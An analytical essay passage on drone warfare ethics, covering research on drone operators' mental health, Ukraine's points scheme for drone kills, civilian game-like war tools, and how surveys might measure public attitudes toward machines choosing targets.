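Studies of the operators' health also count against the idea that they felt nothing. In a survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, published in 2014, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found that 4.3% reported symptoms that fitted post-traumatic stress disorder. A year earlier, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber had found that drone pilots received mental health diagnoses at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for age, deployments and other differences. This is evidence that the work can harm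 operators, although long shifts also cause strain. It doesn't show how seriously an operator takes a strike at the moment of firing, because someone who treats it lightly then can still be distressed by it years later.

Unlike the crews Alston had in mind, Ukrainian crews are not killing from safety. The Guardian places them between 250 metres and three kilometres from the front line, where Russian drones can reach them. The rules for claiming points also make them look at what they have done. The explosion destroys the attacking drone's camera, so somebody has to film the result, and in the Washington Post's example a second drone zooms in on the dead man's face. Looking at faces might keep the killing from feeling like a game, or it might equally dull the crews' response, as repeated play of a violent game dulled players' guilt in the experiment by Grizzard and colleagues.

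### Soldiers and civilians

Even if the points make killing easier for Ukrainian crews, they may not have the same effect on other people. These soldiers are under orders, defending their own country against an invasion, and their comrades may die if they hesitate. Voters in the United States or Japan who consider whether a machine should choose targets face none of these pressures. Unlike visitors to the Moral Machine, the soldiers also didn't choose the scheme, and their units need the drones, so their participation shows little about whether they approve.

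The reactions on Threads are a poor guide to what Ukrainian civilians think. Several people who replied to Fedorov seem to have been soldiers, and they objected to poor coordination more than to assigning a value to a life. None of the replies that dev.ua quotes mentions AI.

Ukrainian civilians have also been willing to take part in the war through game-like tools. Al-Majdalani describes Play for Ukraine, a version of the number puzzle 2048 that sent traffic to overload Russian websites while people played, and a government chatbot through which citizens report Russian troop movements. A report can lead to a drone strike on the marked location. Taking part shows support for the country's defence, but giving the army information does not mean agreeing that a machine should decide whom to attack.

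A survey could separate these attitudes by asking Ukrainians whether units should earn equipment for results, whether kills should count as results, and whether a drone should ever choose its own target. People could easily answer yes to the first two and no to the third. To learn how much of any approval came from the points and how much from the invasion, pollsters would also have to ask in Ukraine in peacetime, or in another country at peace.
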